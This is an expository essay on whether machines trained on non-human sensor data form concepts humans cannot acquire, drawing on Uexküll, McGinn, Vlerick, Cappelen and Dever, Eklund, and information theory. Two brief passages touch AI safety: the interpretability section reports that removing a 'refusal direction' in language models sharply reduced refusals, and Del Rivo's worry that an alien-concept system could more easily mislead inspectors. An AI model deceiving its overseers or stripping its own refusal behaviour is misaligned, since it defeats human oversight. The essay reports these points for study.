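# New Senses and New Concepts in the Umwelt Argument about Machine Abstractions

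## The umwelt argument and the two claims it joins

The umwelt argument holds that a machine trained on measurements no human sense delivers, such as radio echoes or the output of a chemical sensor, will form concepts that humans cannot grasp. Concepts here are ways of grouping cases that one can use to classify, predict and reason. The argument joins two claims, inferring the second from the first. The first is that the machine detects quantities for which people have no receptors. The second is that it sorts the world into categories people cannot form. Nobody disputes the first claim for a machine with a radio antenna. The second is far more ambitious, and much of its appeal comes from being paired with the first.

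### Umwelt

The umwelt argument takes its name from biology. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (2010), first published in German in 1934, Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for "environment", to mean the part of the world that an animal can perceive and act on. He asked his readers to picture a flowering meadow and to draw a bubble around each animal in it, containing everything accessible to that animal. Inside the bubble, many of the meadow's qualities vanish and new connections appear among those that remain.

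The honeybee is a good example because its color vision is well understood. Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014), in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*, describe three types of light receptor in the bee's eye, with peak sensitivity at wavelengths of 344, 436 and 544 nanometers (billionths of a meter). The first peak is in the ultraviolet, which human eyes hardly register, and the other two are in the blue and the green. Bees see red poorly, but the popular claim that they cannot see it is slightly too strong. *Why Are So Many Bird Flowers Red?* explains that intense red light up to 650 nanometers still excites the green receptor, although a bee then has little except the strength of that one signal to tell a red flower from a green leaf.

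Bees also see a color that no person has ever seen. Daumer mixed pure lights and found that bees see ultraviolet combined with light from the long-wavelength end of their range as a distinct color, "bee purple". Humans know what light produces it, can build a lamp that emits that light, and can predict how a trained bee will respond.

An umwelt depends on more than receptors. Uexküll described one oak tree as several humans and animals encounter it. An old forester sees a few cords of wood, while a little girl sees a wicked face in the bark and takes fright, although both have the same kind of eyes. In a companion essay in the same volume, he reported experiments by Sarris on a dog that had learned to sit on a chair at the command "chair". The dog would also look for other seats, including ones that no person could use. People can see everything in that dog's category, and they can learn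 the category from a sentence or two. So Uexküll's word "umwelt" covers both what a creature senses and how it groups what it senses.

The word is also ambiguous in a way that matters for machines. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, distinguishes two uses. When Uexküll studied behavior from outside, an umwelt was a set of features that a species selects from its surroundings. It was a private stream of experience when he wrote about life from the inside, closed to every other creature and, for humans, even to other humans. Only the first use helps the umwelt argument, because private experience also separates any two people, and they can still share concepts.

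Uexküll thought that umwelten belong to living subjects, so he would have objected to the idea of a machine with an umwelt. He classed telescopes, microphones and radio sets as "perception tools", which extend the perception of the person who uses them. Applying his term to artificial intelligence (AI) therefore drops a condition that was very important to him, but the argument depends only on the idea that different sensors select different features.

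### Why it matters what a model has learned

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which process an input through many stages of simple arithmetic. Training gradually adjusts the numerical settings of that arithmetic until the outputs fit the data. Each stage produces a list of intermediate numbers, and these lists are the network's learned representation of the input. They are "learned" in the sense that no programmer chose what the numbers should stand for. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, where inputs that the network treats alike tend to be close together. Differences between points can also carry meaning. In Word2Vec, an early system that turned words into such lists, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a point near "queen".

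Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a network track. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that searches the network's activity for a property the researcher has already named. Or the researcher can use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into many features, few of them active at once, and then inspect each feature for a theme. Researchers can also intervene on a pattern to test whether it affects the model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in language models' activity associated with refusing requests. Removing it sharply reduced refusals, and adding it increased them.

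Suppose a network predicts a disease from tissue samples better than any pathologist. It must be exploiting some regularity in the samples. If people can learn the category it uses, that regularity becomes part of medicine, and doctors can test it, explain it and apply it elsewhere. If they cannot, they have reliable predictions but don't know why the network makes them. Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also raises a safety worry, pointing out that a system that reasoned with unfamiliar concepts would be harder to inspect and could more easily mislead its inspectors.

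### The argument in premises

Written out, the umwelt argument goes as follows.

1. What a creature or system can detect depends on its sensors.
2. Some machines have sensors unlike human ones, so they detect quantities for which humans have no receptors.
3. A learner builds its concepts out of the quantities it detects.
4. So such a machine will form alien abstractions, categories that match no human concept.
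5. A mind can acquire a concept only if its own senses register the quantities that make up the concept.
6. So humans cannot acquire the machine's concepts.

Several writers come close to this argument. The abstract of *The Umwelt of Artificial Intelligence* begins it, arguing that because the intelligence and senses of AI have a different origin, it is reasonable to expect an AI system's umwelt to resemble ours even less than other animals' umwelten do, with consequences for transparency and explainability. Murdeshwar, in a paper for a 2022 lecture series on Uexküll at the University of Tartu, likewise infers a different experience of the (digital) world from different sensory abilities. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) supports the comparison with animals by arguing that people understand why a bird flies off or a bee stings, because they too run from danger and fight back, but have no such kinship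 with an AI.

These are claims about dissimilarity, but the conclusion in step 6 is about impossibility. Getting from one to the other requires premise 5, which the reader has to supply. Step 4 is also weaker than it looks, because new inputs often lead to old concepts. A network trained on infrared pictures of houses, for example, may learn nothing stranger than "badly insulated wall", a concept every builder already has.

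Del Rivo reaches a similar-sounding conclusion without appealing to the senses. The essay gives three reasons to expect alien concepts from a very capable AI. First, reality underdetermines concepts, because there may be many ways to divide it up, and human needs and brains have selected a parochial few. Second, more useful abstractions than ours may exist, and a system under pressure to predict well would tend to find them. Third, the truth about the world may itself be very strange, so that concepts become less like ours as they become more accurate. Each reason would apply even to a machine with exactly human eyes and ears. Del Rivo also mentions an opposing consideration, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world's own structure pushes nearly all learners toward the same concepts.

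The essay's forecast for different kinds of concept is awkward for the umwelt argument, because Del Rivo expects alien concepts mostly where the senses matter least. For perceptual concepts such as dog, chair or round, Del Rivo thinks a system that already picks out the right things is unlikely to drift toward alien ways of doing so, since there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people use. Del Rivo thinks alien concepts are very likely in fundamental physics and mathematics, and in chess-like special-purpose domains, where the players invent the categories along with the game. No experiment supports this forecast, but it shows that one can believe firmly in alien abstractions without believing that sensors produce them.

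Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, give an example that suggests the same thing. Lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. Investigators give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports, economic figures and traffic logs, all of which a person could read. The system singles out a cause that involves some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The cause might be a known disease, but it might also be something that fits none of our categories, so that people would struggle even to say what kind of thing they were looking for.

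### Two questions, four cases

*Sensory access* is the ability to register a quantity, with one's own receptors or through an instrument. A *new concept* is one that people did not have before but may be able to learn. An *unformable concept* is one that people could not acquire even with instruments, notation, teaching and time. Whether humans have receptors for a machine's inputs is a separate question from whether they can form its concepts, so there are four combinations of answers.

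| | People can form the concept | People cannot form the concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs that human senses also receive** | A dog's category of "seat", which includes seats no person could use | Hypothesis only: a feature in a language model that groups a broken promise, a turn in a piece of music and an exception to a legal rule by a relation nobody could ever grasp |
| **Inputs for which humans have no receptors** | Bee purple, a color that contains ultraviolet light | Hypothesis only: a category of smells in the signals of an electronic nose that no graph, formula or course of teaching could convey |

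Both cells on the right contain hypotheses. The top one adapts an imagined case from Pierucci and colleagues, who argue that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They leave it to experiments to determine whether any model does.

Confirmed examples would be hard to get. Pierucci and colleagues stress that researchers can locate a pattern in a model, measure when it is active, alter it and record the effects, all without being able to say what it stands for. Such a pattern would be a candidate for an unformable concept. To confirm it, someone would have to show that no future notation or teaching could help people form the concept, and repeated failures to name it are not enough to show that. The lack of confirmed cases is also only weak evidence that no such concepts exist, because probes and similar methods start from concepts researchers already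 have and so mostly find familiar ones.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also establish something known to be false. The charge against the umwelt argument is that premise 5 does this, as applying the premise to people shows.

Step 6 depends on the assumption that a mind can acquire a concept only if its own senses register the quantities that make up the concept. This assumption is false, because humans have concepts of infrared light and radio waves. Human eyes have no receptor for infrared, and although skin warms under strong infrared, people cannot tell from the warmth that its cause is a kind of light. Humans have no receptor of any sort for the radio waves that carry a broadcast. But physicists sort these waves by length, predict how they will bend and reflect, and design antennas around the predictions. They have had the concept of infrared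 since an experiment with thermometers in 1800.

The closing chapter of Uexküll's own book contains the counterexample. It describes the umwelt of a physicist who studies waves with instruments that yield an image of them, and who can then establish that visible light is continuous with the waves nobody sees. *Reflections on "Can AI Understand Our Universe?"* (2025) extends the point to quantum mechanics and relativity, which also lie beyond human perception, and likens the way AI builds knowledge from numbers, images and text to the way humans use instruments. The comparison is close, because a neural network does not receive infrared light directly either. A detector turns the light into numbers, and the engineers who built the detector can plot the same numbers on a screen.

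A defender could repair premise 5 by counting instruments as senses. The premise then becomes quite plausible, but it no longer separates people from the machine, because people can use the machine's instruments too. A defender could also make the claim about experience instead of concepts, and say that humans will never know what it is like to see ultraviolet. That may be true, but it leaves them just as able to classify, predict and reason with ultraviolet.

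The most serious reply is that infrared is a valid but easy case. Infrared is light with a longer wavelength, so a person who understands light only needs to extend one familiar scale. A machine's category might depend on thousands of quantities at once, in a combination with no short description, and people could well be unable to learn it. But the obstacle would then be complexity rather than missing receptors, since a category built from thousands of entries in ordinary hospital records would raise the same difficulty.

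### The strong version and the weak version

The charge of proving too much applies only to the strong version of the umwelt argument, which concludes that people *cannot* form the machine's concept, whatever help they get. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls such a limit cognitive closure. The weak version concludes that people *would not* form the concept if left to their own senses, needs and habits. For nearly all of history nobody had the concept of radio waves, and then people learned it. This example refutes the reasoning behind the strong version and illustrates the weak one.

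Most of what these writers describe is of the weak kind. Del Rivo compares an advanced AI's concepts to the electronics of a physicist who arrives in the year 500 and struggles to explain how they work. That is a teaching problem, which a long enough course would solve. Pierucci and colleagues discuss work by Artiles and colleagues on research ideas that are scientifically coherent but unlikely to occur to existing communities. Once someone states such an idea, scientists can evaluate it like any other.

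Pierucci and colleagues want to defend a stronger claim than this, but their wording often stops short of claiming impossibility. They define their target as representations with no adequate counterpart among the concepts available to human interpreters, and those concepts change over time. They come closest to the umwelt argument when they discuss artificial touch and smell. An electronic nose represents a chemical by how an array of gas sensors jointly responds to it over time, and a network trained on those signals may draw useful distinctions for which humans have "no natural perceptual category or compact linguistic description". Electrical impedance once lacked both, but engineering students now learn it in their first year.

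A better candidate for the strong version comes from Cappelen and Dever and doesn't involve exotic sensors. They imagine an AI map-maker that can redesign its own methods. It adopts stranger and stranger projections, gives up ordinary geometry and merges spatial, temporal and political relations into one scheme, until its maps are incomprehensible to us. Even so, they conclude that people could find ways to communicate with systems like this. People might learn an alien category from examples, or find a concept of their own that comes close enough. They might also adopt a new word and stipulate that it applies wherever the machine's category does. This last option is easy and always available, but it provides less understanding than it seems to. A doctor who uses a word for "whatever the system is picking out" can talk about the category and look up its members, but may still be unable to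 recognize the next case without consulting the machine.

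## Philosophers on the limits of the senses and the limits of concepts

Premise 5 of the umwelt argument says that a mind can have concepts only of quantities its own senses register. Infrared light is a counterexample, but a defender might suspect that it is a lucky exception and that there are deeper reasons to expect human concepts to have limits. Several philosophers have offered such reasons. McGinn, who has developed them furthest, rejects premise 5.

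### McGinn on two kinds of closure

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans cannot say how because they cannot form a concept of that property. He called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to grasp that property. A person who merely lacks the concept today is therefore not closed to the property. Closure is also relative to a type of mind. McGinn presumes that monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron, and he sees no guarantee that humans are not closed to other properties.

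*Perceptual closure* is a mind's inability to perceive some property with its own senses. McGinn thinks this is "hardly to be denied", because species differ in what they perceive and none perceives everything, at least without artificial instruments. His example is the invisible part of the electromagnetic spectrum, which is as real as the visible part whether or not a given creature can form any idea of it.

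McGinn also describes a mind in which the two kinds of closure go together. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that ideas are copies of impressions, so thought cannot go beyond what the senses and feelings supply. A mind limited in this way, which McGinn calls a Humean mind, could not represent the properties of atoms. It might notice that something needed explaining, but it could not understand an explanation that mentioned those properties. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but that dogs and monkeys perhaps have minds like this. Premise 5 in effect describes a Humean mind, and the umwelt argument would work quite well for a creature that had one.

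Later in the paper McGinn writes that "perceptual closure does not entail cognitive closure". He argues that people can acquire a concept of something unobserved by hypothesizing that it lies behind what they observe. He mentions quantum theory and cosmology, where nobody expects to perceive every property the theories refer to. So a leading defender of cognitive closure rejects the inference from limited senses to limited concepts, which the umwelt argument needs.

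His own argument for closure relies on a further principle, which he calls homogeneity: roughly, reasoning from observations leads only to concepts of the same general kind as the observations. People arrive at the concept of a molecule, for example, by conceiving of smaller versions of objects they can see. Observing a brain reveals things and processes laid out in space, and McGinn thinks that no spatial property could make it intelligible that the brain is conscious. Introspection reveals conscious states, but not how they depend on the brain. He sees no other routes to the missing property and concludes that neither of these leads to it.

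This principle doesn't help the umwelt argument much. Any category a machine builds from radio echoes is a pattern in physical measurements of delay, frequency and signal strength, so people who have the same measurements are already reasoning from data of the right kind. Homogeneity would stop them only if the thing to be explained never appeared in the data, as McGinn thinks is true of consciousness. The principle is also vague about what counts as the same kind. An electromagnetic field is not a small version of anything visible, yet physicists have the concept.

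### Limits that come from the mind's own structure

A more general argument for conceptual limits does not involve the senses. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, draws it from the work of Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor started from the observation that any theory of the mind has to assume the mind has some built-in structure, because things with no structure, such as bricks, don't learn. Vlerick reconstructs the argument as follows.

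1. Human minds have built-in structure.
2. Built-in structure limits which beliefs a mind can entertain.
3. A mind with such limits is closed to some true and significant beliefs about the world.
4. So human minds are closed to some true and significant beliefs about the world.

Fodor's theory sets quite rigid limits on the concepts people can have. He held that every primitive concept, meaning one that does not break down into others, is innate, and he counted "proton" among them. On his theory, people can make new concepts only by recombining innate ones, and nothing guarantees that the possible combinations include the concepts needed for a true science. Vlerick finds this theory very implausible, and asks whether Aristotle was really born with the materials for thinking about protons and computers. But one can reject the claim that "proton" is innate and still keep the four steps.

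The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing *problems*, which humans could in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which human biology puts permanently out of reach. Heredity was a problem, not a mystery, even before the discovery of the structure of DNA. Chomsky supposed that people have an innate capacity for science, with its own scope and limits, much as he supposed they have an innate capacity for language that suits them to some possible grammars and not others. Scientists of another species might have a different capacity and arrive at theories that no human could.

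Neither Fodor nor Chomsky claims to know which truths people cannot grasp. Their arguments do not involve sensors, so they also give no special support to the umwelt argument. A person who gained a bat's hearing would face the same limits as before. A neural network also has built-in structure, so by the same reasoning it has limits of its own. The fact that every mind has a structure is not enough to determine whether those limits allow a network to form concepts that people cannot.

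### Two ways of locating a point

Vlerick accepts that human minds have biological limits but rejects the inference in step 3. One of his objections is that Fodor and Chomsky confuse a representation with the thing it represents. A mind that cannot represent something in one particular way may still be able to represent it in another.

He imagines two creatures that can both pick out a point in space. The first uses a pair of numbers on two axes. The second divides space into frames, divides the frame that contains the point into smaller frames, and repeats this until it has narrowed in on the point. If the point lies three tenths of the way across a square and seven tenths of the way up, the first creature represents it as (0.3, 0.7). The second chooses the upper-left quarter of the square, then the lower-right quarter of that, then the upper-left quarter of what remains. After ten such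 steps, its frame is less than a thousandth as wide as the original square. The second creature might never be able to think in coordinates, but it can still locate the same point to any precision.

Vlerick suggests that people miss this distinction when they think of true beliefs as mirror images of the world, with exactly one accurate picture for each fact. He prefers a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a representation fits the world as clothes fit a body. Many garments can fit the same person, although many others won't.

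The example also applies to a machine. The numbers inside a network that picks out a group of tissue samples are one way of representing that group, and a pathologist's description might be another. People who cannot think in the network's way could still have a concept that covers the same samples and supports the same predictions. The example cannot show that such a description always exists, because Vlerick chose two creatures that can both find the point, and a third creature could have no means of representing space. But he claims only that limits on how we represent do not by themselves imply limits on what we represent, and the example is enough to support that claim.

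### The assisted mind

Vlerick also objects that defenders of closure judge human thought by what the brain can do unaided. He thinks they should consider the *assisted mind*, which is a person together with instruments, notation, computers and other people. McGinn illustrated human limits by remarking that people walk well, swim with effort and shouldn't even attempt to fly. Vlerick replies that airplanes let people fly.

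He describes several sorts of help. Scientists divide their work among many people and build on earlier generations, so no single mind has to produce a theory from scratch. Writing stores more than anyone can remember, mathematics lets people calculate what nobody could intuit, and instruments supply data that the senses do not. A reasonably competent ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve problems that would defeat an adult without those tools or the mathematics that goes with them.

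People can also gain access to a category through other people. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can sort elms correctly by asking a botanist. The philosopher Rellihan, whose argument Vlerick discusses, concludes that this person has acquired the concept. Vlerick disagrees because he sees a concept as a way of representing things, and the person has only gained access to the things represented. People use concepts to predict and reason as well as to classify, so the person has at most part of one. A doctor who must consult a machine about each new case is in the same position.

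Vlerick raises a reply on McGinn's behalf. Instruments and computers provide more data and processing power, but people may lack a *kind* of concept that no amount of extra power would supply. McGinn makes the same point about brains in his 1989 paper. He writes that our descendants will still be unable to solve the problem of consciousness, however large their frontal lobes become, if they keep forming empirical concepts from perception and introspection.

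Vlerick answers that aids change how people reason as well as how much they can process. Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. Vlerick thinks any unassisted person would conceive of them that way. But Einstein, working with mathematics and two centuries of physics, replaced that picture with relativity, so Kant's claim does not hold for assisted minds.

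This is a good answer to the claim that aids can *never* supply a new kind of concept, but the reply from kinds is partly right. A thermometer placed beyond the red end of a spectrum gives only a temperature reading, and somebody had to form the hypothesis of invisible light to explain it. If the human ability to form hypotheses has fixed limits, they could carry over into every tool people invent and every notation they can use. The example of relativity cannot rule this out, because it is a case where the limits turned out to be absent.

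McGinn later proposed that people understand a subject by finding its basic elements and the laws by which they combine, as geometry builds figures from lines and planes. He called this "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", and argued that consciousness and free will cannot be understood this way. If he is right, people might be unable to understand a category that combined thousands of measurements and had no separable parts, whatever sensors had produced the measurements. But Vlerick points out that economics, climate science and epidemiology do not fit this pattern, because they rely heavily on statistics. People therefore seem to have at least one other way of understanding things.

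### A true theory that nobody can grasp

The word "grasp" in the conclusion of the umwelt argument is ambiguous. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish two meanings of "understanding". One is having a theory that describes the world correctly, as part of a connected body of beliefs that is responsive to the facts. The other is having an intuitive sense of understanding a theory, which is possible even when the theory is false. They call the inability, in principle, to understand a true theory intuitively *psychological closure*, and they reserve *cognitive closure* for the inability to produce the true theory at all.

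Either ability can be present without the other, so a mind can be in one of four situations with respect to a property of the world.

| | **People have an intuitive grip on a theory** | **People have no intuitive grip on the true theory** |
|---|---|---|
| **The true theory is within reach** | They can find the true theory, and it makes sense to them | They can find the true theory and use it, but it never makes sense to them |
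| **The true theory is out of reach** | They are comfortable with a false theory | They cannot find the true theory, and would not grasp it if someone handed it to them |

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn overlooks the top right cell. He concludes from people's bafflement about consciousness that they cannot find the true theory, when the bafflement shows at most that they would be uncomfortable with it. Vlerick and Boudry's example is quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. People may never find this intuitive, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe how such particles behave. If quantum mechanics is correct, physicists have a true theory of something they cannot picture. Similarly, mathematicians handle infinity with equations but struggle to imagine infinite space.

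Vlerick and Boudry cite Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun moves around the earth, as their example of the comfortable false theory. It fits their table only loosely, because people believed Ptolemy for centuries and then found a better theory, so the truth was never out of reach in principle. A clean example would need a truth that no human could ever discover, and they do not claim to have one.

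Much of what people find disturbing about alien concepts belongs in the top right cell. Engineers might measure a machine's category, write an equation for it and use the equation to predict new cases, yet still feel that the category makes no sense. That would be psychological closure at most, and the feeling can fade. Vlerick and Boudry quote Robert McCauley's observation that the ideas that the earth moves and that microbes can kill once offended common sense as badly as quantum mechanics does now.

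However, having an accurate network is not enough to put people in that cell. For Vlerick and Boudry, representing something means translating some of its properties into an intelligible medium, and a table of millions of trained numbers is hardly intelligible. A hospital that has only the network has correct answers but no theory, so it remains open whether a theory is within its reach.

### What it is like to be a bat

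People also call a mind alien when they cannot imagine what its experience is like. Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is the standard source for this idea. Bats find their way by emitting calls and listening to the echoes. A person might learn everything about a bat's calls, ears and brain without knowing what perceiving by echo is like for the bat.

McGinn agrees with Nagel here and treats the bat as a real case of cognitive closure. In his view, nobody can form the concept of a type of experience without having experiences of that type. A person born blind cannot grasp what seeing red is like, though this leaves open how much else they can know about red. Complexity doesn't explain this limit, because McGinn regards the properties of experience as simple. So for concepts of *experience*, something like premise 5 may well be true. Nagel was more hopeful. He speculated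 that an "objective phenomenology" might one day describe experiences in terms that don't depend on having them. McGinn doubts that this idea is even coherent.

Whichever of them is right, the bat example does not show that bats can detect or classify things that people with instruments cannot. Microphones pick up the high-pitched calls that human ears miss, and people can measure the things a bat must tell apart to hunt. For example, sound travels about 340 meters a second, so an echo that returns after ten milliseconds comes from an object about 1.7 meters away. Vlerick observes that a bat using echoes and a frog using its eyes can both represent where a fly is, although they represent it differently.

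Two creatures could also have identical experiences and sort them under different concepts, as Uexküll's forester and little girl suggest. A machine might have no experience at all, and its categories could still be very strange.

### Could we recognize or describe alien contents?

The cases so far involve a category that people struggle to form. A more radical possibility is that a machine's outputs have meanings so unlike ours that people could not recognize them as meanings. Cappelen and Dever discuss this possibility using two technical terms. The *content* of an expression is what it means, and its *metasemantics* is whatever makes it mean that, such as speakers' intentions or a community's conventions. They argue that AI systems might be alien in either respect, and that the two are independent, so a system could arrive at ordinary human meanings by a very unfamiliar route. In the abstract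 of a talk on the subject, AIH Lab's *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics*, they describe their work as exploratory and largely an effort to convince readers that such things are possible.

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why we might be unable to translate what an AI system says. People might see that the system was sorting things intelligently but find that none of their own categories sorted them the same way. Or the usual method of working out an unknown language might not work, because it assumes that the speakers have beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have nothing like a desire.

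If translation fails, people might look for a content of their own that plays a similar role. For example, some philosophers think that "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything. Someone who recognized only descriptions could treat each "ouch" as the report "I am in pain". This would not be exactly right, but it would work in most conversations.

People might also adopt the alien content by deferring to the machine. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two kinds of deference that are easy to confuse. Suppose we introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever an AI system detects when its red light flashes. In semantic deference, the word *means* "whatever the system detects when its red light flashes", so it is easy to introduce but little more than a label. In metasemantic deference, the system picks out a particular property and our deference makes "gloobish" mean that property directly, which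 gives us a new word with the alien content. Cappelen and Dever see this second kind as the valuable one, but they are unsure it would work with a machine, because deferring to someone may involve respecting them and crediting them with knowledge.

Another difficulty is recognizing alien content. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who believes that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex replies that these are human requirements, and that rocks mean things by having quartz crystals in the right places. The reply is absurd, but if alien metasemantics is possible, someone has to explain why. Cappelen and Dever argue that if a meaning is a condition under which a statement is true, then whatever fixes meanings must be able to distinguish situations in which statements are true from those in which they are not,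 and an arrangement of crystals cannot do this. But this explanation assumes that alien contents are still truth conditions, so it does not help if they are something stranger.

For those cases Cappelen and Dever move up a level and ask why some facts and not others fix meanings, and they accept that such questions can go on without end. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts this hierarchy. If each level determines the one below it, the chain of dependence never stops, and many philosophers think such chains are impossible. He thinks it is simpler to distinguish a general theory of what gives any expression its meaning from narrower theories about particular languages.

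Eklund also sorts the examples, and his sorting shows how mild most alien categories would be. The mildest resemble "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Nobody would group things this way, but the definition takes one sentence and uses only familiar colors and a date. Eklund allows that some categories of this type might be too strange for people to learn in practice. Words for them would still work as ordinary descriptive words do, so he does not call a language alien merely for containing them.

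Eklund reserves the term "alien" for languages that differ in structure. They might have no words for things or properties and instead use parts of speech with some other role, or they might contain nothing that is true or false. A language can be odd without being alien in this sense. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund mentions the imaginary language in a story by Jorge Luis Borges that replaces "The moon rose above the river" with "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". He points out that Borges has only given verbs the central role, and verbs are quite familiar. Mahant (2025), reviewing Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, writes that people can make the unfamiliar familiar by examining and using it, whereas human concepts and language fall short of describing the alien.

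In the most recent contribution to this debate, *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) argues that no language is alien in Eklund's sense. Suppose that angels have a word, "flurg", for some part of reality that is neither an object nor a property. We can introduce a word and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had anticipated this, and replied that our word would refer to the same thing without displaying its structure as the angels' word does. Richardson answers that we could also stipulate that our word has the same logical form as theirs, or at least the features of that form that matter.

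Richardson concedes that such stipulations may be impossible in practice, and claims only that nothing rules them out in principle. This considerably weakens the result as evidence about human limits, because a stipulation that nobody could ever carry out does not help anyone acquire a concept.

Richardson does not think that borrowing the angels' word provides full understanding. Someone who uses the borrowed word can know that it refers to whatever the angels refer to, which is indirect understanding. Direct understanding would mean thinking the angels' thought upon hearing the word, and that might take mental capacities humans lack. Richardson therefore locates the alien in cognition rather than language, and allows that there may be facts no human could represent in thought. So even a philosopher who denies that any language is out of reach leaves room for concepts humans cannot form.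 No one in this literature links such concepts to sensors, however. Eklund's AI systems, for instance, learn from large collections of text.

### What argument without observation can settle

One coherent counterexample is enough to show that an inference fails. McGinn's hypotheses about unobservable things provide such a counterexample to the inference from missing senses to missing concepts. An argument can also show that closure is possible. In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu (2016) agrees with McGinn that if the world exists independently of our minds, some of it may be beyond us. He adds that this leaves open whether any of it is, and if so which parts.

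McGinn's argument faces a problem when he moves from possible limits on human concepts to actual ones. He holds that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation, but that humans cannot reach it because the property that explains consciousness is not spatial. Demircioğlu objects that people call Descartes's theory of the soul unnatural precisely because it appeals to something non-spatial. If Demircioğlu is right, McGinn's reason for thinking the explanation is out of reach is also a reason for thinking that no natural explanation exists.

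A long failure to solve a problem is also weak evidence that humans can't solve it. Fodor, reviewing McGinn's collected papers in the London Review of Books, noted that pessimists generalize from a history of failure, while optimists remember problems that looked hopeless until somebody had a good idea. Vlerick argues that establishing closure would require showing that no possible aid could ever make up for the limits of the brain. Nobody can survey the aids of the future, just as Aristotle could not have foreseen the tools that led to relativity.

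Optimists should be cautious too, because they share the same ignorance. Vlerick and Boudry end by assuring scientists that there is no reason in principle why Chomsky's mysteries cannot be removed. Yet they also say that nobody can assess the limits of science from an armchair, and admit in a footnote that they have not shown the human mind to be free of closure. Their argument defeats one case for mysteries but does not rule out others.

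The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained about Colin McGinn that someone who sets limits to human powers should at least look at the concepts available to people who have the new technology. The same advice applies to a trained network. Researchers can give people the network's data, along with graphs, notation and lessons, and test whether they learn to sort new cases as it does. If they succeed, people can form the concept, but failure could mean either that they can't or that the lessons were bad.

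## Formal accounts of missing information and different categories

A person who cannot sort cases as a machine does may be missing data, in which case a better instrument or display will help. Or the person may have all the data but not know the rule for dividing it up, in which case a lesson might help but an instrument will not. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can distinguish these situations because it measures how much an observation reveals, regardless of whether anyone is able to use it.

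### Entropy and mutual information

Let Y stand for whatever someone wants to predict, such as whether a patient has a disease. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about it in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y, and p(y) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

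Let X be what people observe. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for an ideal reasoner who knows X. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is zero when X and Y are independent, meaning that neither gives any clue to the other.

Now let Z be the reading from a machine's sensor. For the claim of new access, the reading must reveal something about Y that X doesn't already reveal. The *conditional* mutual information measures this:

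I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

The machine has new access to Y when I(Y;Z|X) > 0. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses an equivalent formula in one of its proofs. The formula measures how much, on average, the probabilities one would assign to Y from X and Z together differ from those one would assign from X alone. It is positive exactly when the sensor would sometimes change the probabilities that an ideal reasoner who already knew X would assign to Y.

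An exotic sensor may provide no new access in this sense. In a well-lit hallway, an infrared camera (Z) and an ordinary camera (X) both show whether someone is at the door (Y), so the infrared picture adds nothing and I(Y;Z|X) is zero. A reading can also be uninformative alone but informative in combination with another. Suppose X and Z are independent fair bits (each is 0 or 1 with equal probability), and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Z alone provides no information about Y, but someone who knows X can determine Y from Z.

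The answer also depends on what counts as X. If X covers only what people perceive unaided, new access is common. If X includes a copy of the machine's readings, I(Y;Z|X) is automatically zero, because a second copy of a reading adds no information. A defender who repairs premise 5 by counting instruments as senses is, in formal terms, including those readings in X.

### A coin and a two-color display

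Suppose a fair coin lies in a closed box and Y is the side facing up. People see only the outside of the box, so X has nothing to do with Y, and H(Y|X) is 1 bit. The machine has a sensor that works through the lid and gives the wrong side 10% of the time, whichever side is up. For someone who has the reading, the remaining uncertainty is

h(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

Therefore I(Y;Z|X) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The sensor is right nine times out of ten but supplies just over half a bit, because its user never knows which readings are wrong.

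An engineer now connects the sensor to a display that turns red for heads and blue for tails. Each color corresponds to exactly one reading, so the display passes on all 0.531 bits. Anyone who can tell red from blue can bet on the coin as well as the machine can, and will lose one bet in ten.

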